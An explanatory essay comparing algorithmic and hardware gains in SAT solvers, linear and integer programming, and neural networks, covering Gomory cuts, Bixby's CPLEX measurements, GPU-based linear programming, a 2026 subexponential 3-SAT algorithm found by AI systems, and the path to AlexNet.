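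The test also leaves out much of the improvement of the late 1990s, because all three old solvers already learned clauses. Some other solvers of that period did far worse even on the 2019 machine, where Satz (1998) solved 9 problems and Sato (2000) solved 19. The researchers also ran programs by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who wrote solvers of several generations in a uniform style. On the 1999 machine, Knuth's plain backtracking solver solved 6 problems and his clause-learning solver solved 31. On the 2019 machine, the backtracking solver solved only 4, although it solved 45 when another program simplified the formulas first.

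Some features of the study's design favoured software. The researchers used only solvers that run on a single processor core, since old PCs had just one, and this excluded hardware gains from adding cores. They also allowed each solver 512 megabytes of memory. Intel machines rarely had more than that even in 2002, and a typical PC of 1999 would have had less. Still, for problems of this type, better software could have improved the performance of a well-equipped 1999 PC roughly as much as the next twenty years of gains in single-core speed did. The study compared the number of problems solved, which doesn't give an exact factor for the improvement.

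### How much faster did planning software become?

Studies of linear and integer programming report speedup factors from timed runs. Bixby recalls a 1986 comparison in which a linear-programming package on an IBM PC was 166 times slower than the leading package on a mainframe. The mainframe was about 15 times as fast as the PC, so software accounted for the remaining factor of roughly 11. Yet by the mid-1980s many people in the field thought the methods had matured and only the machines would improve.

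By Bixby's measurements, better algorithms made linear programming about 3,300 times faster from 1988 to 2004, and better machines made it another 1,600 times faster, for a combined speedup of 5.28 million times. (The source's table gives the machine factor as 2,000, but its total fits only 1,600.) *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2017) reports the effect of software alone on one production-planning model with about 400,000 constraints and 1.6 million variables. On the same Pentium 4 computer, the 1988 version of the solver CPLEX took 29.8 days, the 1997 version an hour and a half, and the 2003 version 59 seconds.

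Bixby ran twelve versions of the solver CPLEX, released between 1991 and 2007, on 1,892 integer programs from industry and universities. He used identical machines and limited each run to 30,000 seconds. Multiplying the average gains from one version to the next gave a speed-up of more than 29,000 times. Later gains from Gurobi, a competing solver, brought the total to about 1.3 million times by 2017. A chart by Bixby in *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) extends the series to 2019 and reaches 3.5 million times, again without counting faster hardware.

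Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, found much smaller gains. The last column of the table below converts each study's algorithmic gain into the time software took to double in speed.

| Type of problem and source | Period | Gain from algorithms | Gain from machines | Doubling time for algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, Bixby | 1988–2004 | 3,300 | 1,600 | 16 months |
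| Linear, Koch and colleagues | 2001–2020 | 9 | 20 | 6 years |
| Integer, Bixby | 1991–2007 | 29,000 | not given | 13 months |
| Integer, Koch and colleagues | 2001–2020 | 50 | 20 | 3.4 years |

Most of the difference probably comes from the dates. Linear-programming software had already improved enormously by 2001, and Bixby agrees that the standard algorithms have hardly improved since 2004. The largest single gain in integer programming came in 1998, three years before the later study begins. Individual processors were also improving much less by 2012. Most of the extra power then came from putting more cores on a chip, and these programs could make only limited use of them.

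The averages also handle hard problems differently. Nobody can calculate a speed-up for a problem that the old program never finishes. Koch and colleagues say that their figures considerably underestimate progress because, in any reasonable time, the old programs could not solve many problems that now take seconds. Bixby's method counts such a failure as 30,000 seconds. This includes those problems in the average, but *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) points out that it still makes the old versions look faster than they were. Bixby also averaged the speed-up between each pair of versions over the problems that at least one of them could solve. The set of problems therefore changed from pair to pair, and the product of the averages is not the speed-up for any particular problem.

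Bixby also had a conflict of interest, because he co-founded the companies that created CPLEX and Gurobi. This gave him access to old versions and customers' problems that outsiders lacked, but also a reason to present the progress in a good light. His 2012 history puts Gurobi's improvement between versions 1.0 and 5.0 at a factor of 16.2, while the 2017 slides put it at 9.3. A difference of that size hardly matters to a total of a million, but it is a reason not to quote the total to two digits.

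Bixby's slides also compare solving integer programs with 2017 software on a 1991 machine and with 1991 software on a 2017 machine. He says the new software on the old machine would be about 300 times faster, which implies that hardware had improved by a factor of around 4,000. Unlike the SAT researchers, Bixby presents no run on an actual old computer, and a 1991 machine would have struggled to hold many of today's problems in memory. For problems that did fit, the old machine could have solved them far faster with the new software, and a good part of that gain came from mathematics that researchers had already published.

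### The cut that nobody tested

The clearest example is the mathematician Ralph Gomory's technique of adding new constraints, called cuts, to an integer program. A cut removes fractional solutions without removing any whole-number ones. In the workshop, each chair or shelf takes three hours in total, and there are ten hours in the day. Adding the two constraints gives 3x + 3y ≤ 10 for x chairs and y shelves, so x + y can be at most 3⅓. Since x + y must be a whole number, we can add the cut x + y ≤ 3, which removes the fractional plan of 1⅔ chairs and 1⅔ shelves. The corners of the remaining region with the largest total are two chairs and one shelf, or one chair and two shelves. Both are whole-number plans, so an ordinary linear-programming method now finds the answer without branching.

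Here it was easy to spot the cut. Gomory found a formula that produces one mechanically from any fractional solution. Let s and p be the unused hours of sawing and painting. When the linear-programming method finishes, it leaves a set of equations, one of which is

x + ⅔s − ⅓p = 1⅔

Write −⅓ as −1 + ⅔, and move the whole-number parts to the right:

⅔s + ⅔p − ⅔ = 1 − x + p

The right side must be a whole number, because x and p are. The left side can't be lower than −⅔, because unused hours are never negative. The smallest whole number the two sides can equal is therefore 0, so s + p ≥ 1. At least one of the ten hours must go unused, leaving nine, which is enough for three items.

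*The Ongoing Story of Gomory Cuts* (Cornuéjols, 2012) traces the history of a method for finding plans in whole numbers. Gomory needed such a plan while working for the Navy in 1957 and invented the method in a few days. When he mentioned it to another specialist, Martin Beale, Beale replied, "but that's impossible". Gomory then proved that the method always finishes and programmed it at night on a machine with room for about 100 characters of memory and 120 instructions. The instructions for the linear program and for the cut did not fit in the machine at the same time, so he had to swap boards by hand at every round. The machine could handle problems with four or five variables.

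The results caused great excitement in early 1958. That summer Gomory wrote a version in the new programming language FORTRAN, which solved most problems quickly but ran for a very long time on one of them. More tests at IBM from 1959 were just as unpredictable. In 1960 Gomory published a stronger version, the mixed-integer cut, which also works when only some of the quantities have to be whole. Three years later he described these cuts as "almost completely computationally untested".

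They stayed that way for thirty years. Textbooks and research papers of the late 1980s and early 1990s called Gomory's cuts elegant but impractical, because a program would need far too many of them, and one paper ruled out combining them with branch and bound on large problems. Cornuéjols found little evidence in the literature for these claims. The poor reputation seems to have come from using the first version alone on very small computers, and then spread to a different version that almost nobody had tried.

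In 1993 Cornuéjols persuaded a doctoral student, Sebastian Ceria, to try the mixed-integer cuts on a standard collection of test problems. Branch and bound alone solved 55% of them, and branch and bound with the cuts solved 86%. On the problems both versions solved, the one with cuts was faster on average, and at least ten times faster in a couple of cases.

One referee wrote that the paper reporting the result contained "nothing new" and asked for a section of theory, and another distrusted the numbers enough to request the code. The associate editor recommended rejection, but the editor overruled the recommendation and the paper appeared in 1996.

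### Why the cuts worked in 1993

Cornuéjols gives three reasons why this trial succeeded where earlier attempts had failed. Ceria's program added all the cuts available from a fractional solution at once, whereas Gomory had added them one at a time. It also combined the cuts with branching. Finally, linear-programming software had become more numerically stable by the early 1990s.

Researchers could have tried adding many cuts at once and combining them with branching much earlier, since branch and bound dates from 1960. The combination would have been awkward on computers of the 1960s. The version of the IBM 7094 that ran one leading program had only tape storage, so the search had to follow every branch to the bottom before trying another. Machines of the early 1970s removed that restriction. Software of the 1970s could also quickly re-solve a linear program after a small change, which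 branching requires and which works equally well when cuts are added.

Numerical instability is a better reason for the delay. A program calculates each cut from rounded numbers and then uses the cut in further calculations. A slightly wrong cut can remove the best solution, and the program will then report a worse plan without warning. This still happened occasionally in 2012, even though commercial solvers took extra steps to prevent it. With the software of 1965, it might have happened often enough to make the method useless. The cuts may not have been practical until the supporting software improved, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole delay from 1960 to 1993 to neglect.

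It is hard to say how much of the delay was due to neglect, because nobody tested the idea in the intervening years. If linear-programming software was good enough by the late 1970s, the idea went unused for about fifteen years. If the software only became good enough around 1990, the wait was three years, plus several more before companies adopted the result. Trials were unlikely in either case, because developers wrote the best commercial solvers as closed systems, often in assembler for one type of machine, and researchers could not easily call them from their own programs. CPLEX changed this in 1988 by offering its linear-programming solver as a library that others could build on.

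### The backlog of 1998

Commercial developers had left more than Gomory's cuts unused. In 1983 and 1987, researchers added other kinds of cuts to two commercial solvers, along with techniques for simplifying a problem before the search. The modified solvers solved real problems that had seemed intractable. Even so, according to Bixby, the integer-programming methods in commercial products remained largely those of the 1970s. The products got faster only because computers and linear-programming methods did. Bixby blames this stagnation on the success of the 1970s programs, which were good enough to dominate the market.

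CPLEX's developers went through some thirty years of published theory for version 6.5 and put in as much of it as they could. Bixby dates the release to 1998, while Cornuéjols writes that CPLEX and other commercial solvers adopted Gomory's cuts from 1999. Version 6.5 was more than ten times as fast as the version before it, the largest gain in the series. The next largest, a factor of nearly 5.5, had come a few years earlier from a better linear-programming method. Computers that doubled in speed every eighteen months would have taken about five years to become ten times as fast.

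To see what made a 2002 version of CPLEX fast, its developers switched off one feature at a time and measured the effect on 106 problems. Cuts of all kinds made the solver 54 times faster, simplifying the problem beforehand 11 times, choosing better variables to branch on 3 times, and quick searches for good solutions 1.5 times. If hardware doubles in speed every 18 months, it takes between eight and nine years to become 54 times faster.

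Gomory's share is harder to work out. Switching off the mixed-integer cuts while seven other types were still running made the solver 2.5 times slower, a bigger slowdown than for any other type. But this understates their value, because the second most useful type, worth a factor of 1.8, is another form of the same cut and would have made up for much of the loss. Gomory's contribution to this solver therefore lies somewhere between a factor of 2.5 and a factor of 54, and both figures are averages over problems that differed greatly.

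### Linear programs on graphics chips

In recent years hardware has again been ahead of software, this time because of a new type of chip, the GPU. The two classic methods of linear programming make poor use of its parallel processing. The simplex method moves from corner to corner of the region of possible plans, and each move depends on the one before. In 2012, Bixby reported essentially no success in running it in parallel. Interior-point methods, which cross the middle of the region, do run in parallel, but most commercial versions end with a simplex calculation to clean up the result. Both methods also depend on factorising large matrices, which means rewriting a table of numbers in a form that makes its equations easy to solve.

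First-order methods avoid the factorising. *cuPDLPx* (Lu, Peng and Yang, 2025) describes a family of such solvers that began with PDLP, a program for ordinary processors. In the workshop example, PDLP would keep a provisional plan and provisional prices for an hour of sawing and an hour of painting. If the plan uses more sawing hours than the workshop has, the price of sawing goes up. The next plan then makes less of any product that costs more at those prices than it earns. The plan and prices adjust to each other until they settle. Each round only has to add up the hours the plan uses and the cost of each product at current prices. A problem with a million constraints has a million separate sums, and a GPU can do huge numbers of them at the same time.

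The basic method converges slowly, so PDLP's developers added improvements such as restarting from a better point when progress meets certain conditions. A GPU version, cuPDLP, appeared in 2023, and companies including Gurobi and Nvidia have since drawn on this work for their own solvers. Nvidia had opened its GPUs to general programming in 2007, which suggests a lag of up to sixteen years. The real lag was probably shorter, because large linear programs need a lot of memory and the early chips had much less than the 80-gigabyte H100 that cuPDLP ran on.

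Solvers for linear programs kept improving quickly once they used methods suited to GPUs. On the same H100, cuPDLPx was 2.5 to 5 times as fast as cuPDLP on one standard set of problems and 3 to 6.8 times as fast on another. About 20% of the gain came from rewriting the program in a faster language, and Lu and colleagues credit the rest to changes in the algorithm. Comparisons with older methods are harder to interpret. *cuPDLP-C* (2023), for example, ran its GPU solver on an H100, a data-centre chip, and the conventional solver on a desktop processor, so the timings reflect the price of the machines as well as the quality of the methods. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, lists the use of GPUs for linear programs among the improvements still under way.

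### A faster SAT algorithm, in theory

A major advance in theory does not always make existing computers more useful. In 1979 the mathematician Leonid Khachiyan proved that the ellipsoid method solves every linear program in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The result was celebrated, but *The Mathematics of László Lovász* reports that no implementation has performed well in practice, despite serious attempts. In October 2026, AI systems found an algorithm for SAT that raises the same issue in a much more extreme form.

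The algorithm refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999. The hypothesis is that, for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT (the version of SAT with at most three variables in each clause) needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. Researchers used it to show that hundreds of other problems must be hard as well. OpenAI announced a refutation on October 26, and Anthropic published its own within about a day. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on October 16, with no human input, while writing 14 million tokens (pieces of words).

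Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, gives the new running time in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Leaving out a smaller factor, the number of steps is at most

2^(C × n × log log n / √(log n))

where C is a constant. As n grows, the fraction shrinks towards zero, so the exponent eventually drops below cn for any c. But it shrinks extraordinarily slowly. Suppose that C were 1 and take logarithms to base 2. With 65,536 variables, log n is 16, its logarithm is 4 and its square root is also 4. The exponent is then simply n, and the algorithm is no better than trying every combination. At 2²⁵⁶ variables the exponent has fallen to n/2. The best earlier algorithms take about 1.307ⁿ steps, or 2^(0.386n), whatever the size. The new one would overtake them at around 2⁵⁶⁰ variables, while the observable universe contains something like 2²⁶⁶ atoms.

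The real constants are worse. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculated the formula size at which the proved bound beats the best earlier methods, then lowered that size by improving parts of the algorithm. For 3-SAT in general, the estimate fell from 2^(2.2 trillion) variables to 2^(8.6 billion). For counting the solutions of formulas with only one clause per variable, the crossover is at about 2⁴²⁰ clauses.

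These sizes follow from how the algorithm works. It turns the formula into a network of tables, all linked to one another, and rewrites the calculation as a sum of faster ones. It then merges groups of tables and repeats the process. Each extra level multiplies the exponent by a fixed fraction, about 0.7 in the best version, but also squares the number of tables, from 4 to 16 to 256 to 65,536. Winning on general 3-SAT requires reducing the exponent to roughly a ten-thousandth, which takes more than 25 levels. By then the number of tables has tens of millions of digits. Majdoddin proves that no algorithm in a broad class that includes this one can win on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. A practical version would need a different kind of step, which no known construction provides.

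OpenAI's algorithm is no more practical. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Stefan Szeider, one of the three researchers who ran the SAT time-leap test, works out from OpenAI's paper where its method stops being an exhaustive search. The version with the best bound tries every combination on any formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which covers every formula that could fit in the memory of any computer. So the refutation has not let existing machines do any more than they could before, and the solvers of 2019 would beat both algorithms on every problem in the time-leap set.

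It has also changed little in the theory of how hard other problems are. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that most results that relied on the hypothesis survive with slightly weaker numbers if researchers replace it with an older conjecture from 1990, which the new algorithms don't contradict. Computational Complexity adds that the algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, the classic planning task of finding the shortest route through a set of cities, because translating that problem into 3-SAT creates too many variables.

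The hypothesis never limited how much faster solvers could become in practice. It allowed for an algorithm that takes 2^(0.001n) steps, which would handle 10,000 variables in about a thousand steps. Theorists study the hardest formulas of each size, whereas working solvers exploit regularities in the problems people give them. Fichte and colleagues note that no good theory yet explains why the practical techniques work so well, so mathematics offers little help in estimating how much faster SAT solvers could still become on existing computers.

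## Why did neural networks take until 2012 to succeed?

A neural network needs training before anyone can use it, and researchers had a workable training method by 1986. In 2012, AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto, won a photograph-recognition contest by such a wide margin that most of the field switched to neural networks within a few years. The Toronto researchers had trained it on programmable GPUs, a kind of chip that had been on sale since 2001.

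### How a neural network learns

A network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the total, and passes the result to the next layer. In a network that reads digits, the first layer receives the brightness of each pixel, and the last has ten units, one for each digit. The weights start random, and training adjusts them to bring the network's outputs closer to the known answers for a set of examples.

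Backpropagation works out all the adjustments together. Suppose a chain has one input, one middle unit and one output, leaving out the simple function. The input is 2, the first weight is 0.5 and the second is 3, so the middle unit gives 1 and the output is 3. If the right answer is 2, the output is 1 too high. The output rises by 1 for every 1 added to the second weight, and by 2 × 3 = 6 for every 1 added to the first. Multiplying both figures by the error, which is 1, and lowering each weight by a hundredth of the result changes the second weight to 2.99 and the first to 0.44. The output falls to about 2.63.

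The step for the first weight reuses the 3 that already lies on the path to the output. Because of this reuse, finding the adjustments for millions of weights takes only a few times as much work as computing one answer. But as the correction travels back, each layer multiplies it by the slope of that layer's function, and many early networks used an S-shaped function whose slope is never more than a quarter. After nine such layers, with weights of about 1, at most one part in 262,144 of the correction is left, so the early layers hardly learn.

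Seppo Linnainmaa published the general method behind backpropagation in 1970, and Paul Werbos proposed using it for neural networks in 1974. It became widely known in 1986 through a paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams. In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs used it to train a network to read handwritten postcodes. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy re-created their experiment in 2022.

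LeCun's network was convolutional. In a plain network, every unit has its own weight for every input. A convolutional network instead slides a small grid of weights, perhaps five by five, across the picture to detect the same feature, such as an edge, at every position. This requires far fewer weights. AlexNet's first layer has 34,848, but it would need about 44 billion if each of its 290,400 units had a separate weight for each of the 150,528 input values.

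By 1998 LeCun's group had a convolutional network that misread 0.8% of the digits in MNIST, a collection of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images that became the standard benchmark. This was a good result, but other methods did equally well. *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, 2003), a paper from Microsoft, includes a comparison in which a support vector machine, which separates classes of examples by finding the boundary with the widest margin, had an error rate of 0.6%. Support vector machines were also easier to train and had a tidier theory, so researchers in the late 1990s had good reasons to prefer them.

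### Disguising a network as a picture

Graphics cards became programmable in 2001, when Nvidia's GeForce 3 let programmers run short programs for each point or pixel on the screen. For several years those programs could only draw, so anyone who wanted a different calculation had to set it up as a drawing task. To multiply two sets of numbers, for example, they stored each set as the colours of a picture and had the chip draw a rectangle in which each pixel's colour was the product of the corresponding colours in the two pictures.

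A neural network mostly multiplies and adds, so it suits this approach. Oh and Jung (2004), in *GPU implementation of neural networks*, collected many inputs into one large table, so that a whole layer became a single multiplication of two tables. Their network, which detected text in images, ran about 20 times as fast on an ATI Radeon 9700 Pro as on a CPU, even though converting the data into pictures took almost 90% of the GPU's time. But the network was small and already trained, and training is harder to do on a GPU.

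Microsoft's handwriting group had a greater need for speed, because training a recogniser took more than three weeks for some languages. In December 2003, three researchers, Steinkraus, Buck and Simard, filed for a patent on speeding up machine learning with GPUs. Their paper *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms* (2005) describes how awkward the work was. The program for one pixel could not read the results for neighbouring pixels, so adding up a row of numbers took several rounds of drawing, each of which shortened the row. Training a network with only two layers took about twenty different drawing programs.

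The speedup was small. With 1,000 units in the middle layer, an Nvidia GeForce 6800 Ultra trained the network 3.3 times as fast as a plain program on a 3 GHz Pentium 4. Intel's tuned mathematics library made the same Pentium 2.2 times as fast, so the GPU was only 1.5 times as fast as the Pentium with the library. With 200 units, the Pentium with the library was faster than the GPU. A rival ATI card was 7 times as fast as the plain program, but it rounded numbers to 24 bits. Training consists of many tiny adjustments, and the rounding lost enough of them to double the error rate.

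Kumar Chellapilla, Sidd Puri and Patrice Simard found much the same for convolutional networks in *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing* (2006). They rearranged the sliding grids into one large multiplication, which made the network run 2.4 to 3 times as fast on an ordinary processor. A GPU version ran 3.1 to 4.1 times as fast as the original program. Most of the improvement therefore came from a better program for the processor people already had.

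### From CUDA to AlexNet

In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, a programming language similar to C that let people write ordinary programs for its newer GPUs. Ian Buck, one of the three Microsoft patent applicants, had by then moved to Nvidia and led the work. Reported speed-ups rose from about 3 times to between 10 and 100 times. In *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors*, Scherer and Behnke (2009) trained convolutional networks about a hundred times as fast as on a CPU and expected this to make it practical to use such networks on high-resolution photographs.

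*Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (Raina, Madhavan and Ng, 2009) tested a GTX 280, a gaming card with 240 small cores, on deep belief networks, which learn patterns in unlabelled examples. On standard models of this type, the card was 12 to 72 times as fast as a dual-core processor running a highly optimised library. The largest model tested, with 45 million weights, could learn from a million examples in 29 minutes on the card, compared with more than a day on the processor. Other groups had kept their deep belief networks to between 1.6 and 3.8 million weights because larger ones would have taken weeks to train.

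In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) deliberately used an old method on the same card. They trained plain networks with up to nine middle layers on MNIST, using ordinary backpropagation. They slightly distorted every training image in a new way each round, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice. The GPU made the training calculations 40 times as fast. Their best network had 12 million weights, trained for almost five days and misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits. The previous records were 39 and 40 errors.

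AlexNet classified photographs instead of digits. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012; republished with a new prologue in 2017) describes a network with five convolutional layers, three fully connected layers, 650,000 units and 60 million weights. It learned to sort photographs into a thousand categories from 1.2 million labelled examples. Training took five to six days on two GTX 580 graphics cards, with half the network on each because it didn't fit into one card's 3 gigabytes of memory. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, a variant's five best guesses missed the right category for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

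| Source | GPU | Card on sale from | Speed-up over a processor | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and Jung (2004) | Radeon 9700 Pro | 2002 | 20 | Running a small network that finds text |
| Steinkraus and colleagues (2005) | GeForce 6800 Ultra | 2004 | 3.3, or 1.5 over tuned software | Training a two-layer digit reader |
| Raina and colleagues (2009) | GTX 280 | 2008 | 12 to 72 | Training on unlabelled images |
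| Cireşan and colleagues (2010) | GTX 280 | 2008 | 40 | Training deep digit readers |
| Krizhevsky and colleagues (2012) | Two GTX 580s | 2010 | not given | Training on 1.2 million photographs |

Every group in the table used a card that had been on sale for about two years or less. Very few people thought of training networks on GPUs, but those who did tried it promptly. *Implementing Neural Networks on GPU Hardware* (Gauntt, 2010) put the annual improvement in GPUs at two to three times that of ordinary processors, so a researcher who had tried one in 2005 and given up would have had a badly outdated view of GPUs by 2009.

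The larger speed-ups in the table depend a good deal on the CPU program the GPU was compared with. Cireşan and colleagues mention that special CPU instructions could in theory have made training on the CPU up to four times as fast. If their CPU program did not use those instructions, the GPU's speed-up over a well-tuned program may have been closer to 10 times than to 40. Raina and colleagues' figures are more dependable because they compared their GPU with two CPU cores running the best library they could find.

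### Would plain backpropagation have worked earlier?

Cireşan's experiment comes close to a controlled test of what had been missing, since the training method was more than twenty years old. Many people believed that backpropagation could not train deep networks from random starting weights. In 2006, Hinton and others had found a way around the problem by first training each layer separately on unlabelled data, and this revived interest in deep networks. Cireşan and colleagues left out that step, along with convolution and every other refinement except the distorted images, and still matched the best results. (They beat the record by four digits in 10,000, which could easily be luck, but nobody had expected plain networks to come near it.)

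Their training times show why nobody had done this before. If the GPU was 40 times faster than a 2010 processor, the best network would have needed about six months on that processor. Cireşan and colleagues estimate that processors were at least 20 times slower in the late 1990s, when researchers first tried plain networks on MNIST, so training it then would have taken more than ten years. Their smallest network, which misread 0.49% of the digits, took 23 hours to train on the GPU. It would have needed around six weeks on a 2010 processor and about two years in the late 1990s. These are upper estimates, because the GPU distorted the images only 10 times faster.

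Early in training, error rates on the GPU fell below 1% in under two hours. The same training would have taken about two months on a PC of the late 1990s and produced a network slightly worse than LeCun's. A researcher who saw that result would have had no reason to continue for another few years. Simard and colleagues had noticed a milder version of this in 2003, when their networks did better than similar ones from eight years earlier. They suggested that one reason was that computers had become about 30 times faster, which let them go through the training images hundreds of times.

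Recognizing digits is a small problem, though, with 784 pixels per image and ten possible answers. A plain network for photographs would have needed tens of billions of weights in its first layer alone, so AlexNet needed convolution, which Cireşan could do without. AlexNet also needed more compute. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011) reported that GPUs had become more than 50 times as fast as standard processors at training large networks. At that rate, AlexNet's roughly eleven days of GPU time would have taken about a year and a half on one processor.

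A rich company could have bought the computation AlexNet needed without any GPUs. *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (Ranzato, Monga and colleagues, 2012) reports that Google trained a network with a billion connections for three days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores. That is 48,000 core-days, dozens of times what AlexNet would have needed by the same rough conversion. Training a single network across a cluster wastes much of the cluster's capacity because the machines spend their time exchanging numbers, but a margin that large allows for a lot of waste. By 2012, and probably some years earlier, lack of compute constrained university groups but no longer the largest companies. Google's network learned from 10 million unlabelled pictures taken from the internet, so its engineers may have been short of labels instead.

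### Did the field lack data?

In 2017, Krizhevsky and colleagues blamed the delay on too little labelled data and far too little computation. A label that picks one category out of a thousand conveys about 10 bits of information, so the labels on 1.2 million photographs supply about 12 million bits. That is too few to determine 60 million weights, and a network with so little data tends to memorise its examples. An older collection such as CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training pictures in ten categories, supplies about 170,000 bits.

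AlexNet's developers multiplied the number of training images by 2,048 by cutting slightly smaller patches out of each picture at random and mirroring them. The new images closely resembled one another, so they helped much less than 2,048 times as many distinct pictures would have. But without them, the network overfitted so badly that the developers would have had to use a much smaller one.

The photographs came from ImageNet, which Fei-Fei Li's group presented in 2009 and which grew to more than 15 million images. The group gathered pictures from the web and paid people to label them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs that opened in 2005. Without the web and a cheap way to hire thousands of people, a collection this large would have been extremely expensive. A network like AlexNet therefore could not have learned this task much before 2009, whatever hardware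 its makers had.

For handwritten digits, by contrast, a lack of data may account for a few years of the wait, and slow computers for the rest. MNIST was available from 1998, and researchers were already distorting its images to get more examples. The elastic distortions that Cireşan's group used, which imitate the small tremors of a hand, come from Simard's 2003 paper.

### Did it lack techniques?

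AlexNet used several techniques that were new or unusual at the time, and its makers measured how much some of them helped. Rescaling each unit's output according to the outputs of its neighbours reduced the error rate on an earlier version of the contest by 1.2 percentage points. Slightly overlapping the regions that the network summarises reduced it by 0.3 points. Both gains are small compared with AlexNet's eleven-point lead over the runner-up.

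The rectified linear unit mattered more. It replaces the S-shaped function with max(0, x), which leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Its slope is 1 for any positive total, so corrections don't shrink as they pass back through it. In a test on CIFAR-10, a network with these units reached a set level of accuracy six times as fast as one with the older function. Krizhevsky and colleagues say they could not have experimented with such large networks without these units. If the factor of six carried over to AlexNet, each training run with the older function would have taken more than a month.

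A sixfold gain is worth about four years of hardware progress by the conversion used for chess and planning software, which assumes one doubling every eighteen months. Any programmer could have made the change at any time since 1969, when Kunihiko Fukushima used the same function in a model of vision. This is the closest parallel in the history of neural networks to Gomory's neglected cuts, although the sixfold figure comes from a single small network and the gain varies with the network's design.

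Dropout was new in 2012. It switches off a random selection of units, typically half, each time the network processes a training example, so that no unit can rely on particular others. This counters memorisation, the main danger for a network with so many weights and so few labelled examples. Dropout would have mattered less with more data. Cireşan and colleagues did not need it because they could keep generating new distorted digits.

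Better starting weights probably mattered least. Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio published an improved rule for choosing them in 2010, but Cireşan's group drew theirs at random between −0.05 and 0.05, much as Simard's group had seven years earlier, and still trained nine middle layers successfully. Cireşan's group did use a rescaled S-shaped function that LeCun had recommended in 1998, whose slope can exceed 1. So even plain backpropagation included some practical knowledge that the 1986 networks lacked.

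### Were the chips or the researchers at fault?

The jump in speed-ups after 2007 seems to have depended on new hardware as well as better programming tools. Evidence from Microsoft suggests that even if CUDA had existed in 2002, GPUs would not have trained networks forty times as fast right away. The cards of 2004 had no memory that neighbouring calculations could share, and they sent data back to the processor very slowly. Some also rounded too coarsely for training. The GTX 280 had corrected all of these problems, and CUDA reflected the design of this new kind of chip as well as giving programmers a new language.

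Neither Nvidia nor ATI had published details of how their cards' fast internal memory worked, so Steinkraus and colleagues could only guess. They thought this was one reason their programs ran well below the advertised speeds. Better documentation might have made the cards' advantage in 2005 several times larger, though nobody can say by how much.

Most researchers had turned away from neural networks by then. Simard and colleagues recall that in 2000 the organisers of Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS), a leading machine-learning conference, reported that papers with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted. Training had a reputation for requiring "arcane black magic", and few engineers used convolutional networks because they were complicated to program. Around 2012, the leading computer-vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun's group on the grounds that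 a neural network could provide no insight into how to design a vision system.

It is harder to say how much this slowed progress. People had a low opinion of neural networks partly because computers were slow, and the small networks they could train in the 1990s were no better than the alternatives. But that opinion persisted after computers were fast enough to train better ones. In 2003, Simard's group set an MNIST record of 0.4% with a simple convolutional network on an ordinary PC, and suggested that some of the "black magic" of training them had only been a way to cope with slow machines. Few people took up the suggestion. Cireşan and colleagues looked for earlier attempts to train very large plain networks on MNIST and found none.

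Neural networks were never quite abandoned, either. *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013), by Jürgen Schmidhuber, notes that they won three handwriting contests in 2009, and it attributes the digit record of 2010 mainly to a fast GPU program. Schmidhuber was a co-author of that work, so he is not neutral, but the training times support his explanation. With three or four active groups in the world, a good idea might go untried for a year or two. If thirty groups had been active, one of them would probably have trained a large network on a GPU in 2007 or 2008.

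### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery*, an essay by Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, offers a general explanation for such delays. Hooker (2020) uses the term for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. A good idea can also look like a failure for decades because existing machines run it badly. The main example is neural networks, which need huge numbers of simple operations at the same time, while ordinary processors are built to do complicated operations one after another.

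The Microsoft experiments provide some direct evidence that GPUs happened to suit neural networks better than competing methods. Before choosing neural networks, Steinkraus and colleagues considered running support vector machines, decision trees and several other popular methods on the GPU. They ruled these out because the methods fetch too much data from memory for each calculation. The GPU was not designed for any of these methods, but it soon made neural networks dozens of times faster and would have helped the others little.

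Hooker describes the wait for suitable hardware as lost decades and counts them from 1963, when engineers had a method related to backpropagation for planning the paths of rockets and aircraft. Counting from 1986, when training networks with backpropagation became common knowledge, the wait was 26 years. Hooker also concedes that it is hard to work out what would have happened with other hardware, which is a weakness in the lottery account. General-purpose processors of the 1990s were too slow to train a large network, but a neural network chip made with the same technology might have been too slow as well, and there was no ImageNet to train it on. Steinkraus and colleagues at Microsoft wrote that attempts to use special hardware for machine learning usually ended in disaster, and that the machines were typically expensive, badly documented and soon obsolete. One of the three researchers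 had witnessed or taken part in several failed attempts, including some with analogue chips.

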